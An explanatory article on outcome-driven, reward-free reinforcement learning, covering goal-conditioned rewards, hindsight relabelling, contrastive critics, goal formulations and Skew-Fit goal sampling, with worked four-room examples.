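# Outcome-driven objectives for reinforcement learning without a given task

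## What does it mean to train an agent on outcomes rather than on a task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number, and a person normally writes the rule that produces it for one task, such as giving a robot a point for each soda can it picks up or a chess program a point for winning. Outcome-driven objectives instead reward the program for being able to bring about many different results in its surroundings, without a given task. Researchers hope that what it learns this way will be useful when someone later gives it a task. They also call the approach unsupervised or self-supervised reinforcement learning.

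### States, actions and rewards

The standard vocabulary comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who set it out in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The *agent* is the program that learns. Its *environment* is everything it cannot change at will, which for a robot usually includes its own motors and sensors. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the *state*, and chooses an *action*. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent chooses actions according to a *policy*, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards.

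The agent tries to maximise the total reward over time, the *return*. This total could be infinite in an endless run, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10, while at γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

Picture a robot that starts in a hall and at every step can stay where it is or move into any of four rooms, A, B, C and D. Suppose its policy takes it from the hall to B and then to A, where it stays. Its *state occupancy* is the discounted share of time it spends in each place:

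$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t = s)$$

Here π is the policy and $s_t$ is the state at step t. With γ = 0.9, the hall gets 0.1, room B gets 0.09 and room A gets the remaining 0.81. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to 1, so we can read occupancy as a probability distribution. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes it as a discounted frequency of visits.

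If the reward depends only on the state, the expected return is the average reward under the occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts from this identity. For example, if the robot's occupancy of room A is 0.81 and γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 per step in room A gives an expected return of 0.81 / 0.1 = 8.1. Anyone who knows a policy's occupancy can therefore score the policy on any task of this type, including tasks that have not been defined yet.

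Rewards are hard to write well. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess agent that is rewarded for taking pieces and may learn to take them but still lose the game. They advise rewarding only what one wants achieved and leaving the agent to work out how to achieve it. This is good advice for a single task, but someone still has to write a new reward for each new task.

It also matters where the experience comes from. In *online* learning, the agent acts, observes what happens and adjusts. In *offline* learning, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the term, the agent learns from existing data and collects no more. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that offline learning is harder because the data show only what followed from the actions somebody took, and the agent cannot try others. Offline learning is easy to confuse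 with *off-policy* learning, in which an agent learns from data that a different policy produced. Off-policy methods often continue to collect new data, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out.

### Levine's argument

The position paper *Understanding the World Through Action* (Levine, 2021) argues that hand-written rewards limit learning. Levine's concern is scale, because machine learning has done best with very large models and very large, varied datasets, so whatever limits the data also limits the model. Human labelling is one such limit. Unlabelled data is plentiful, but the usual ways of learning from it rely on objectives that people also had to invent, such as predicting the next word or judging whether two altered pictures came from the same image. Such an objective helps only insofar as it correlates with what people later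 want the model to do.

Levine argues that learned systems are useful because their output feeds into decisions that change something in the world. Reinforcement learning trains systems to make such decisions, but a reward for one task leaves most of the experience unused. A thousand hours of recordings from a can-collecting robot would also show doors opening, chairs sliding and bottles tipping over, but a reward for collecting cans gives the agent no reason to learn about these events except where they affect that task. He proposes methods that aim instead to "accomplish whatever outcomes they infer are possible in the world".

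He names three candidates for such an objective.

- The agent could learn to reach any feasible state. The usual tool is a *goal-conditioned policy*, a single policy that takes a desired state as an extra input, so that the robot heads for room D when the input is D.
- The agent could maximise the mutual information between latent goals and outcomes. A *latent goal* is an arbitrary code, say a number from 1 to 8, and the behaviour that goes with each number is a *skill*. The agent earns reward when an observer can work out the number from what happened.
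- The agent could follow an *intrinsic reward*, one that it computes from its own experience, chosen so as to lead to broad coverage of possible outcomes. Paying more for states it has seldom visited is a simple case.

All three still use reward and return, but a general formula computes the reward, so nobody has to write a reward function for the task.

Levine also sets two criteria. A method should learn behaviours that control the world in meaningful ways, and it should have some mechanism for learning to control it in as many ways as possible. One can at least try to count the ways for the second criterion. For the first, he notes that the literature offers a wide range of definitions of "meaningful", but he does not pick one. This matters because a robot that can hold its arm at a million slightly different angles does very well on the second criterion but has learned little that anybody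 would want.

Levine distinguishes outcome-driven objectives from *exploration*, the problem of getting an agent to try enough different things. Exploration methods often seek broad coverage too, but he argues that they provide an objective for collecting data, whereas he wants objectives for using it. Suppose a bonus for rarely visited rooms drives the robot into D. After enough visits the bonus fades, but the logged data remain. Training a goal-conditioned policy on that data produces a robot that goes to D on request. The distinction is less clear than Levine suggests, though, because his own third candidate also seeks broad coverage, and it is not obvious that a coverage objective leaves the agent with any usable control.

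Levine expects such training to give an agent more than a set of skills. To bring about any outcome on demand, the agent must have learned how its actions play out over long periods, which amounts to a kind of model of the environment's dynamics. He grants that training a predictive model directly would probably work too, but argues that accurate prediction has little direct connection with bringing anything about, while goal-reaching is "well-aligned" with that purpose. This argument is plausible, but the paper reports no experiments. Levine also admits to a good deal of guesswork and concedes that reaching goals does not cover every task a reward could specify.

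### Practising in spare time

Levine illustrates the proposal with a hypothetical robot that does manipulation jobs. When a user sets a goal, the robot carries it out. In its "spare time", it imagines outcomes it could produce and practises producing them. Each session improves its understanding of cause and effect.

Few owners would want a commercial robot to play with their dishes, and Levine concedes that the idea might seem far-fetched. His solution is offline learning, which can use recorded movements largely regardless of their original purpose. A robot that spends the whole day on its user's jobs can therefore use the day's recordings as practice for other outcomes. If it knocked over a cup while reaching for a plate, it now has an example of how to knock over a cup. The robot plays only virtually, in its "memories". Levine extends the idea to systems without bodies, such as recommender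 systems and inventory management, where free experimentation may be unacceptable. Tests are needed to show whether offline methods are reliable enough for this approach.

Much of this is older than 2021. In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Kaelbling (1993) replaced the reward with an explicit goal that could change at any time. Kaelbling recounts in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* that every step the agent took could update its estimates for all goals at once, whichever one it was pursuing. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) put a Sony AIBO robot on a baby's playmat with one toy to bite and one to bash. The robot chose actions by how much it expected them to improve its predictions, but typically acted at random one time in five. At first it mostly looked around, but later, in some periods, it matched the right action to the right toy 30 times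 as often as random choice would.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Mutual information and coverage both rest on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

If the robot is equally likely to end up in each of the four rooms, the entropy of its final room is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the robot. If it always ends in A, the entropy is 0. If it ends in A half the time, in B a quarter of the time, and in C and D an eighth of the time each, the entropy is 1.75 bits. Many papers use the natural logarithm and measure entropy in nats, where 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

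Now fit the robot with a hidden switch, and let a coin flip set it. On setting 1 the robot ends in A or B with equal chance, on setting 2 in C or D. Somebody who cannot see the switch faces 2 bits of uncertainty about the room; somebody who can see it faces only 1. That remainder, averaged over the settings, is the *conditional entropy* of the room given the switch. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

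$$I(S;Z) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z) = 2 - 1 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

where S is the room and Z the switch. It comes out the same from the other side, as the general formula in *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) guarantees: the switch alone carries 1 bit of uncertainty, the sight of the room removes all of it, and 1 − 0 = 1. Edward Witten, in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018), tells this as a story about a message, in which mutual information is what Bob learns about the text Alice sent from the text that reaches him. With the robot, the switch setting is the message and the room is what arrives.

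The last quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution P departs from another, Q:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Let P be the distribution of rooms on setting 1, half A and half B, and let Q be the even spread over all four rooms. Then D(P‖Q) = log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. Identical distributions have divergence 0. The order matters, because D(Q‖P) is infinite here. P gives no probability to C and D, which together have probability 1/2 under Q. *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) states the general rule and adds that mutual information is a special case of this divergence. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) defines mutual information this way, as the divergence between the joint distribution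 of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The robot produces four combinations of switch and room, each with probability 1/4. If switch and room were independent, there would be eight combinations, each with probability 1/8, so the mutual information is log₂((1/4) / (1/8)) = 1 bit.

### What counts as an outcome

Levine's sentence doesn't define "outcome", and researchers have interpreted the word differently. The simplest reading is the state in which a run ends. Another is the state occupancy, which *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) mentions in its title. A third is the whole trajectory. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a policy's occupancies from its distributions over trajectories, and adds distributions over summaries of those trajectories.

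Which behaviours count as the same depends on the reading. A robot that goes straight to A and one that stops at B first finish in the same state, but the occupancy of A is 0.9 for the first and 0.81 for the second.

Occupancy also fails to distinguish some behaviors. Suppose the switch has two new settings. On the first, the robot picks A or B by a coin flip and stays there for good. On the second, it flips the coin again at every step to choose its room. Both settings end in A half the time, so the final room gives 0 bits of information about the switch. Occupancy is also the same on both settings, with 0.1 for the hall and 0.45 for each room. But an observer who watches ten steps in the rooms can almost always tell which setting is on, because ten fresh flips all land the same way only once in 512 runs. The mutual information between switch and trajectory is about 0.99 bits. Recording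 actions along with states would also separate the two settings. *AutoQD* (2025) relies on a theorem that, under standard assumptions, the occupancy over state-action pairs uniquely determines the policy.

So an agent has an incentive to learn both of these behaviours if its reward depends on the trajectory, but not if it depends only on the final state. However, a finer description of the outcome is not always better, because two runs that differ by a single pause count as different trajectories, and an agent can accumulate any number of such differences without controlling anything a person would care about.

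## How is reaching any feasible state turned into a reward?

Levine considers goal-reaching perhaps the most direct self-supervised objective. The agent trains a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), where g is the desired state. The reward depends on the goal too, and the agent's score is its expected return averaged over goals. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) writes the objective as

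$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,\,g)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,g)\right]$$

where p(g) is the distribution that supplies the goals. Suppose the four rooms are equally likely goals and the robot earns 1 for arriving, with no discounting. A robot that always heads for A earns 1/4 on average, while one that goes wherever the input directs it earns 1. Choosing good goals to practise is a separate problem, and the formula takes p(g) as given.

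The formula also does not specify the reward r. Levine concedes that r may itself be a manually designed objective, which would move the human design work elsewhere rather than remove it.

### Three candidate rewards

The literal reward for "reach g" is an *indicator*, which is 1 when s = g and 0 otherwise. This works for four rooms but fails for a robot arm whose joint angles are real numbers, because the arm will practically never match a target to every decimal place. Rudner, Pong and colleagues point out in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) that in continuous spaces with some randomness, the indicator is almost surely zero. The agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another.

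The usual repair is a tolerance. *PathBridger* (2026), a recent offline method, pays 1 when

$$\rho(\phi(s),\phi(g))\le\epsilon$$

Here φ picks out the features that matter, ρ measures the distance between them, and ε is the radius of the target. A person chooses all three for the task. When the task is pushing a puck, φ determines whether the arm's final position counts. If ε is too large, the robot gets full reward for stopping short, and if it is too small, success becomes rare again.

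A *negative distance*, r = −‖s − g‖, gives the agent some guidance in every state. But straight-line distance ignores how the agent can move, so a goal just behind a wall looks close even if the way round is long. It also combines quantities with different units, so somebody has to decide how many degrees of joint rotation count as much as a centimetre. Outcome-driven objectives were supposed to remove this sort of hand design. Extra guidance doesn't always help, either. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*'s (2017) experiments, agents learned better from a plain success-or-failure reward than from rewards shaped to guide them gradually. The paper's explanation is that a shaped reward often only approximates the success people want.

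The third candidate is the *log-probability of the goal*, log p(g | s, a), which is higher when the action makes the goal more likely. In a continuous space, p is a probability density. An exact point has probability zero, but its density can still differ between actions, so this reward can distinguish between them when the indicator cannot. However, the agent has to estimate this density from experience.

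### Hindsight relabelling

Even when the reward covers a wide radius around the goal, an untrained robot rarely reaches a distant one. *Hindsight Experience Replay* made failed runs useful by relabeling them as if a state the robot did reach had been the goal.

1. The agent draws a goal, runs its policy for one episode and stores every transition. The reward is −1 in any state that does not satisfy the goal and 0 in one that does.
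2. It picks substitute goals, typically from the states that the episode visited.
3. It copies the stored transitions, replaces the old goal with a substitute and recomputes the rewards.
4. It trains an off-policy algorithm on the originals and the copies together.

Suppose the robot is sent to D but goes from the hall to B, then to A, and stays there for one more step. With D as the goal, the rewards are −1, −1, −1. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) notes that the agent learns little about how to improve from such a run. With A as the goal, the same run earns −1, 0, 0. Replacing the goal is legitimate because the doors lead to the same rooms whatever the robot was aiming for. The learning algorithm must be off-policy because the robot chose these actions while pursuing D.

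*Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) lists four ways to choose the substitute: the last state of the episode ("final"), a state that comes after the transition ("future"), any state from the same episode ("episode"), or any state in the whole memory ("random"). *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) defines the "future" rule as giving the transition at step t a goal state $s_k$ with t + 1 ≤ k ≤ T, where T is the last step. The move from the hall to B can then serve as a success for goal B or as a first step towards A. The substitutes also become harder automatically, because the robot visits only easy states at first and harder ones as it improves.

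Relabelling also avoids the exact-match problem, at least during training. The agent takes the goal from its own run, so some transition matches it exactly, even in a continuous space. The designer still has to choose how close the agent must get to a new goal for it to count as reached.

Relabelling remains standard. *PathBridger* uses it to construct successful examples from recorded data, and *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* uses the "future" relabelling rule. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) uses relabelling without estimating returns. Its agent relabels each run with a goal the run reached, then trains the policy to imitate that run as if it were an expert demonstration.

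### Classifiers in place of rewards

In 2020, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine proposed a different approach, C-learning, which has no reward function. The agent estimates how likely it is, after taking action a in state s, to be in state g k steps later, where k is random and takes each value 1, 2, … with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1). This quantity, written $p_\gamma(g\mid s,a)$, is the state occupancy counted from the next step onwards.

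Estimating a density over camera images or joint angles directly is hard, but training a classifier is routine. Take a state and an action from the data and show the classifier a third state. Half the time this is a state that really came later (label 1), and half the time it is a random state from the whole dataset (label 0). Let C be the classifier's probability for label 1. For the best possible classifier,

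$$\frac{C(s,a,g)}{1-C(s,a,g)}=\frac{p_\gamma(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

where p(g) is now the overall frequency of g in the data. Suppose room B makes up half of the future after the action "go to B", but only a quarter of the dataset. The classifier then sees B twice as often with label 1 as with label 0, so C = 2/3 and the odds are 2. Since p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest odds is also the one most likely to lead to the goal.

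If the examples come from recorded futures, the estimate describes whichever policy made the recordings. C-learning can instead evaluate the current policy from single transitions, because occupancy obeys a recursion:

$$p_\gamma(g\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p(s'=g\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[p_\gamma(g\mid s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. The classifier trains on s′ with label 1 and weight 1 − γ, and on a random state with label 0 and weight 1. It also trains on the same random state with label 1, weighted by γ times its own odds for reaching that state from s′. The classifier thus learns partly from its own predictions one step later, much as in ordinary value learning.

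*Contrastive reinforcement learning*, which Eysenbach, Zhang, Levine and Salakhutdinov introduced in 2022, simplifies this. One neural network turns the state and action into a vector, another turns the goal into a vector, and the inner product of the two vectors is a score f(s, a, g). The function f is the *critic*, which the policy uses to compare actions. Training raises the score when the goal is a state that came later in the same recording as the state-action pair, and lowers it when the goal is a state drawn at random.

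To see what the critic learns, fix s, a and g. Let σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) convert the score into a probability that g is a real future state. With equal numbers of real and random examples, training maximises

$$p_\gamma(g\mid s,a)\,\log\sigma(f)+p(g)\,\log\bigl(1-\sigma(f)\bigr)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives $p_\gamma(g\mid s,a)\,(1-\sigma(f)) = p(g)\,\sigma(f)$. Since σ(f)/(1 − σ(f)) equals e^f, the optimal score is

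$$f^*(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p_\gamma(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

In the example with room B, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. An action after which B made up only an eighth of the future would score −0.69. Dividing by p(g) prevents a state from scoring highly merely because it is common in the data. If the robot spends most of its time in the hall, it will be there after almost any action, so the hall's score stays near zero.

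This result assumes unlimited data and networks flexible enough to represent the ratio. An inner product of two short vectors may not be flexible enough. The positive examples also come from recorded futures, so the critic estimates outcomes under the mixture of policies that produced the recordings, and the current policy may do better. Contrastive reinforcement learning gives up C-learning's recursion so that training looks like ordinary classification. Later researchers have kept the method but made the networks far deeper.

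### Deriving the reward from an inference problem

Rudner and colleagues derive the log-probability reward from the problem of inferring which actions the agent probably took, given that it reached the goal, rather than choosing the reward arbitrarily.

Start with the case in which the agent should be in state g at a fixed time t + 1. Let a prior p(a | s), for instance a uniform one, generate the actions. Then suppose that the run ended in g. Bayes' rule gives the distribution over the runs that could have led there, the *posterior*. The agent cannot simply sample from the posterior, since it controls its actions but not the environment's responses. So Rudner and colleagues look for the policy whose runs have the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. Both distributions contain the same environment dynamics up to the final step, and these terms cancel. The policy then has to maximise

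$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log p(g\mid s_t,a_t)-\sum_{t'}D\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s_{t'})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s_{t'})\bigr)\right]$$

The first term is a reward, the log-probability that the last action takes the agent to g. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior. The reward follows from stating which state the agent should be in and when, so nobody had to choose it separately.

The exact arrival time usually doesn't matter, so the full method treats it as unknown too. If the arrival time has a fixed geometric distribution, the agent receives (1 − γ) log p(g | s, a) at each step and weights everything later by γ. The discount factor γ is then the probability that the agent has yet to reach the goal. In the more general version, the agent adjusts this probability to its situation. The algorithm, Outcome-Driven Actor-Critic (ODAC), trains a model to predict the next state and computes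 the reward from the probability this model assigns to g.

Rudner and colleagues tested ODAC on six simulated tasks: moving around a box in two dimensions, walking a four-legged robot into a given pose, two pushing tasks, opening a window and turning a faucet. They kept the commanded goal fixed and far from the start. ODAC beat hindsight relabelling and two other goal-reaching methods. It also beat hand-designed rewards except on the two-dimensional task, where training with the hand-designed reward was slightly faster at first. These results are averages over four training runs per task. On one of the pushing tasks, ODAC finished with about 35% of the initial distance to the goal remaining.

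In one control experiment, Rudner and colleagues replaced the learned model with a very crude one that always predicts that the next state will be near the current one. Results barely changed. The remaining distance was 34% on that pushing task and 15% on the other, where it was 19% with the learned model. The log-probability under the crude model falls as the goal gets further from the current state, so it is effectively a negative distance. The learned model has a similar form because ODAC uses a Laplace distribution, whose logarithm falls in proportion to the difference in each coordinate between the prediction and the goal. ODAC can learn from data how much each coordinate should count, which improves on choosing the weights by hand. But a person still chose the family of distributions, and Rudner and colleagues acknowledge that a more expressive model may not produce a better policy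 unless its log-density also happens to guide the agent well.

The adjustable discount seems to have mattered more than the model's accuracy. Holding the discount constant raised the remaining distance from 19% to 53% on the second pushing task and from 13% to 37% on the faucet task.

### What counts as reaching a goal?

This leaves open when, and for how long, the agent must be at the goal. *A tale of two goals* (2025) contrasts a maze, where the task ends when the agent arrives, with pole balancing, where the agent has to keep the pole upright until the episode ends. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) separates three formulations that researchers often treat as interchangeable, and matches each one to a form of mutual information skill learning. Here, $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $K$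 is a number of steps.

With a **persistent goal**, the agent earns 1 − γ at every step it spends in g, as an autopilot might for holding a target configuration:

$$J_{\text{Pe}}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Pr(S_t=g)$$

This is the same discounted occupancy that C-learning and contrastive reinforcement learning estimate.

With **exact timing**, only the state at step K counts, as at a scheduled pickup:

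$$J_{\text{ET}}=\Pr(S_K=g)$$

With an **opportunity window**, the agent earns a single reward if it arrives by step K, and more if it arrives sooner, as with a deadline. Let $T_g$ be the first step at which it is in g:

$$J_{\text{OW}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\,T_g-1}\,\mathbf{1}\{T_g\le K\}\right]$$

The three formulations can require different behaviour. Modirshanechi and colleagues imagine an agent that must cross a river, either by a slow, safe bridge or by a jump with an 8% chance of success. Suppose the bridge takes three steps, a failed jump ends the attempt, and the agent can also walk one step along the bank to a spot where a jump succeeds 10% of the time. Let γ = 0.5 and K = 2, and let the agent stay on the far side once it gets there. These numbers satisfy the conditions in the paper's proof.

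| Route | Persistent goal | Exact timing | Opportunity window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | **0.25** | 0 | 0 |
| Jump at once | 0.08 | 0.08 | **0.08** |
| Walk one step, then jump | 0.05 | **0.10** | 0.05 |

A different policy is best in each column. The bridge is reliable but takes too long for the two formulations that stop at step 2. Exact timing does not reward early arrival, so the better, later jump wins. The window discounts that jump by half, which more than cancels its advantage, so the earlier jump wins. Proposition 4.1 in the paper proves that the three optimal policies differ for some environment, horizon and discount factor, but it does not estimate how common such conflicts are in the tasks people care about.

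The paper also identifies cases in which the conflict disappears:

- If only the very next step counts, all three formulations are the same problem.
- If the agent does not know K, and K follows a geometric distribution, exact timing becomes the persistent-goal problem.
- If the window never closes, the persistent goal and the opportunity window share their optimal stationary policies, meaning policies that do not depend on the clock. Every return to the goal is like a fresh first arrival, so a policy that arrives as early as possible from everywhere, including from the goal itself, also collects the most visits.
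- If actions have certain results, the shortest path is optimal for both a persistent goal and an opportunity window of any length.
- If the agent can wait in any state and the window does not discount late arrivals, some policy is optimal for both the window and exact timing. In the river example, setting γ to 1 for the window makes the later jump the best choice there too.

When the world is deterministic and the agent has a waiting action, the single policy of taking the shortest path and then waiting satisfies all three formulations. The four-room robot's world meets both conditions. Some simulated benchmarks are also deterministic, so good performance on them may hide a mismatch that would appear where actions have uncertain results, such as on a slippery floor.

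Each algorithm tends to fit one formulation. Modirshanechi and colleagues pair C-learning and contrastive reinforcement learning with persistent goals, and the simplest form of hindsight relabelling with exact timing. This form of relabelling replaces the original goal with the last state of a fixed-length run.

The river example also shows a bias in relabelling. Out of 100 jumps from the first spot, about eight reach the far bank. Relabelling with the final state gives those eight the far bank as their goal and the other 92 the water. An agent that learned to cross only from the relabelled copies would see eight jumps, all successful. Hindsight Experience Replay also keeps the original goals, so some failures stay in the data, but pure imitation of relabelled runs doesn't keep them. This is a good reason to add negative feedback to imitation, as *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*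 (2025) does.

An objective that counts only the first arrival at a goal gives a robot no incentive to slow down or stay there. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from such an objective and fixes this by requiring several consecutive steps inside the goal region. This is consistent with the result that an endless window and a persistent goal share their optimal policies, because that result assumes that a goal is a complete state, including velocity. If the goal specifies only the position of a robot's arm, the arm can reach it at full speed and fly past.

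### What the values encode about the world

Levine argues that goal-reaching should teach an agent about its environment, and the persistent-goal formulation makes the reason precise. When γ is 0, only the next step counts, so the value of goal g after action a in state s is the probability that g comes next. An agent that knows this value for every goal has a complete one-step model of the dynamics.

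With a larger γ, the same table gives more weight to states further in the future. At γ = 0.9, the random future moment is ten steps away on average. Levine traces this idea to Peter Dayan's *successor representation* of 1993, which records, for each starting state, the expected discounted number of visits to every other state under a given policy. Its entries are persistent-goal values, up to a factor of 1 − γ and the choice of whether to count the first step. An agent can use them without chaining together ten one-step predictions, each with its own error. But the table doesn't preserve the order of events, because it combines early and late visits into a single number.

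A successor representation describes one policy, while a goal-conditioned agent follows a different policy for each goal but needs to learn less about each one. For the policy that heads to D, a successor representation would list the discounted time in every room, but the goal-reaching objective only requires the entry for D. The agent can therefore learn that it will reach D without learning which rooms it will pass through on the way. The trained policy alone gives the best action for each goal but not the probability of success, so anyone who wants the long-horizon model has to keep the critic as well.

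## How does the agent learn which states are feasible and choose goals to practise?

The goal-reaching objective takes the distribution of goals as given. A uniform distribution over four rooms is easy to specify, but a robot that sees through a camera has no list of feasible goals. A 48-by-48-pixel colour image is an array of 6,912 numbers, and nearly all such arrays look like static. Only a tiny fraction show something the robot could see, and the agent doesn't know which ones before it explores. If it drew goals uniformly from all possible arrays, it would spend practically all its practice on images that no action can produce.

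The agent could instead draw goals from the states it has already visited. Those states are feasible, but most of them lie near the start. Suppose the robot has spent 80% of its time in the hall, 15% in room A and 5% in room B. If it picks each visited state with equal probability, 80% of its goals will be in the hall. If it reaches its goals reliably, the next batch of experience will have the same proportions, so more practice will not widen its range.

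Hindsight relabelling helps only with goals that the agent has come across. In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) point out that the chance of reaching a goal through random behaviour falls exponentially with its distance in steps. For example, an agent choosing randomly between two actions makes 20 correct choices in a row about once in a million attempts. They trained an agent with relabelling to lift a box to various heights, and at greater heights it failed to learn the task in a reasonable time.

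### Giving rare states more weight

*Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) makes rarely visited states more likely to become goals. Its objective is to maximise the mutual information between the goal and the agent's final state, which means making the final states as varied as possible while having the goal determine which one the agent reaches. An ordinary goal-reaching method makes the final state depend on the goal, and Skew-Fit makes the final states more varied by repeating four steps.

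1. The agent draws goals from its current goal distribution, pursues them and records the states it reaches.
2. A *generative model*, a neural network that imitates the distribution of its training data, estimates how common each recorded state is. Call this estimate q(s).
3. The agent resamples the recorded states, giving each one the weight q(s)^α, where α is a negative number.
4. It fits the generative model to the resampled states and uses the result as its goal distribution in the next round.

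If p(s) is the true share of visits to s, the ideal weight is 1/p(s), because p(s) × 1/p(s) is the same for every state. But working out p(s) would require an accurate model of both the environment and the policy. Skew-Fit therefore uses the previous round's q(s) as a substitute, and α sets how strongly to correct. After resampling, the share of each state is

$$p_{\text{new}}(s)\;\propto\;p(s)\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

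If the model is exact, so that q = p, this is p(s)^(1+α). The robot's three places then get these shares:

| | Hall | Room A | Room B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.88 bits |
| α = −0.5 | 59% | 26% | 15% | 1.36 bits |
| α = −1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.58 bits |
| α = −2.5 | 1% | 16% | 83% | 0.73 bits |

At α = −1, one round evens out the shares. At α = −0.5 it takes several, because each round replaces the ratio between any two states' shares with its square root. If the robot reaches whatever it aims at, the hall goes from 16 times as common as room B to 4 times, then 2, then about 1.4. After t rounds, the shares are proportional to the original ones raised to the power (1+α)^t. For −1 ≤ α < 0, this exponent shrinks to zero and the distribution becomes uniform. At α = −2.5 the correction overshoots, and the distribution becomes less varied than the one the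 agent started with.

A learned model is never exact, so Pong and colleagues also prove a weaker result. As α moves away from zero, the entropy of the resampled states initially changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{dH}{d\alpha}\right|_{\alpha=0}=-\operatorname{Cov}_{p}\bigl[\log p(s),\,\log q(s)\bigr]$$

If the model tends to assign higher probability to states that are more common, the covariance is positive, and a negative α close enough to zero increases the entropy, though the theorem does not specify how close.

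These gains add up to a uniform distribution only if the policy does not undo them. Pong and colleagues therefore assume that the states the agent reaches are at least as spread out as its goals, which rules out a policy that ignores its goals and stays put. They also assume that the policy and the model respond continuously to changes in the goals, that each round yields unlimited samples, and that every valid state has some chance of turning up in every round. Together, the last two assumptions mean that even the most remote state appears in the first round's data. A real robot collects a limited sample, and reweighting cannot make a state more likely if it is missing from that sample. The theorem explains how Skew-Fit evens out what the agent finds, but finding new states still depends on the agent sometimes missing its goals and ending up somewhere unfamiliar.

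### How Skew-Fit performed

Pong and colleagues first tested the choice of goals separately from learning to move, in a two-dimensional world of four rooms. In place of a learned policy, they used a near-perfect one that put the agent at the valid point nearest to its goal, with a small random error. With α = 0, the agent kept choosing goals near its starting point, whereas with α = −1 its goals spread almost evenly over all the rooms. These conditions are close to the theorem's assumptions, so the test provides little evidence about an agent that can't yet reach its goals reliably.

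In the next test, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to learn to walk through a labyrinth while choosing its own goals. Of six methods, each trained six times, only Skew-Fit made significant progress. The other goal-choosing methods mostly set goals near the start. However, Pong and colleagues used α = −2.5, which is outside the range that their proof for exact models covers. A learned model may understate how unevenly the agent visits states, which could justify a stronger correction. Even so, the result supports the general idea of favouring rare states more than it supports the theorem.

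In three further simulations, a robot arm that received only camera images could open a door, push a puck or lift an object. It was given no goals or task rewards during training. The generative model compressed each image into a short code, and the reward was the negative distance between the codes of the current image and the goal image. Pong and colleagues tested the arm on goals spread evenly over the valid positions. Skew-Fit came closer to these goals than earlier methods, and on the pushing task it halved the final distance compared with α = 0. Without the reweighting, the goals sampled from the model always showed a closed door. On the lifting task, most methods picked up the object at a nearly constant rate throughout training, but the Skew-Fit agent practised lifting more often after it had lifted the object a few times by chance.

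The final experiment used a real robot arm and a real door. After about five and a half hours of training with Skew-Fit, the arm reached the requested door angle almost every time, whereas the same method without Skew-Fit had only begun to open the door after five hours. This is a striking result for a robot that learned from images without a task reward, but it comes from one trained agent per method, tested on five goals every seven and a half minutes, with a person judging success by eye. Another pair of runs might have shown a larger or smaller gap.

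### Other ways to choose goals

Skew-Fit fits its model to real states, but the model can still generate an image of something impossible. If the agent attempts that goal, it ends in some real state, and the model learns from that state instead in the next round. The agent can also avoid the problem by drawing goals directly from the resampled states, as it did in all the robot tests except puck pushing.

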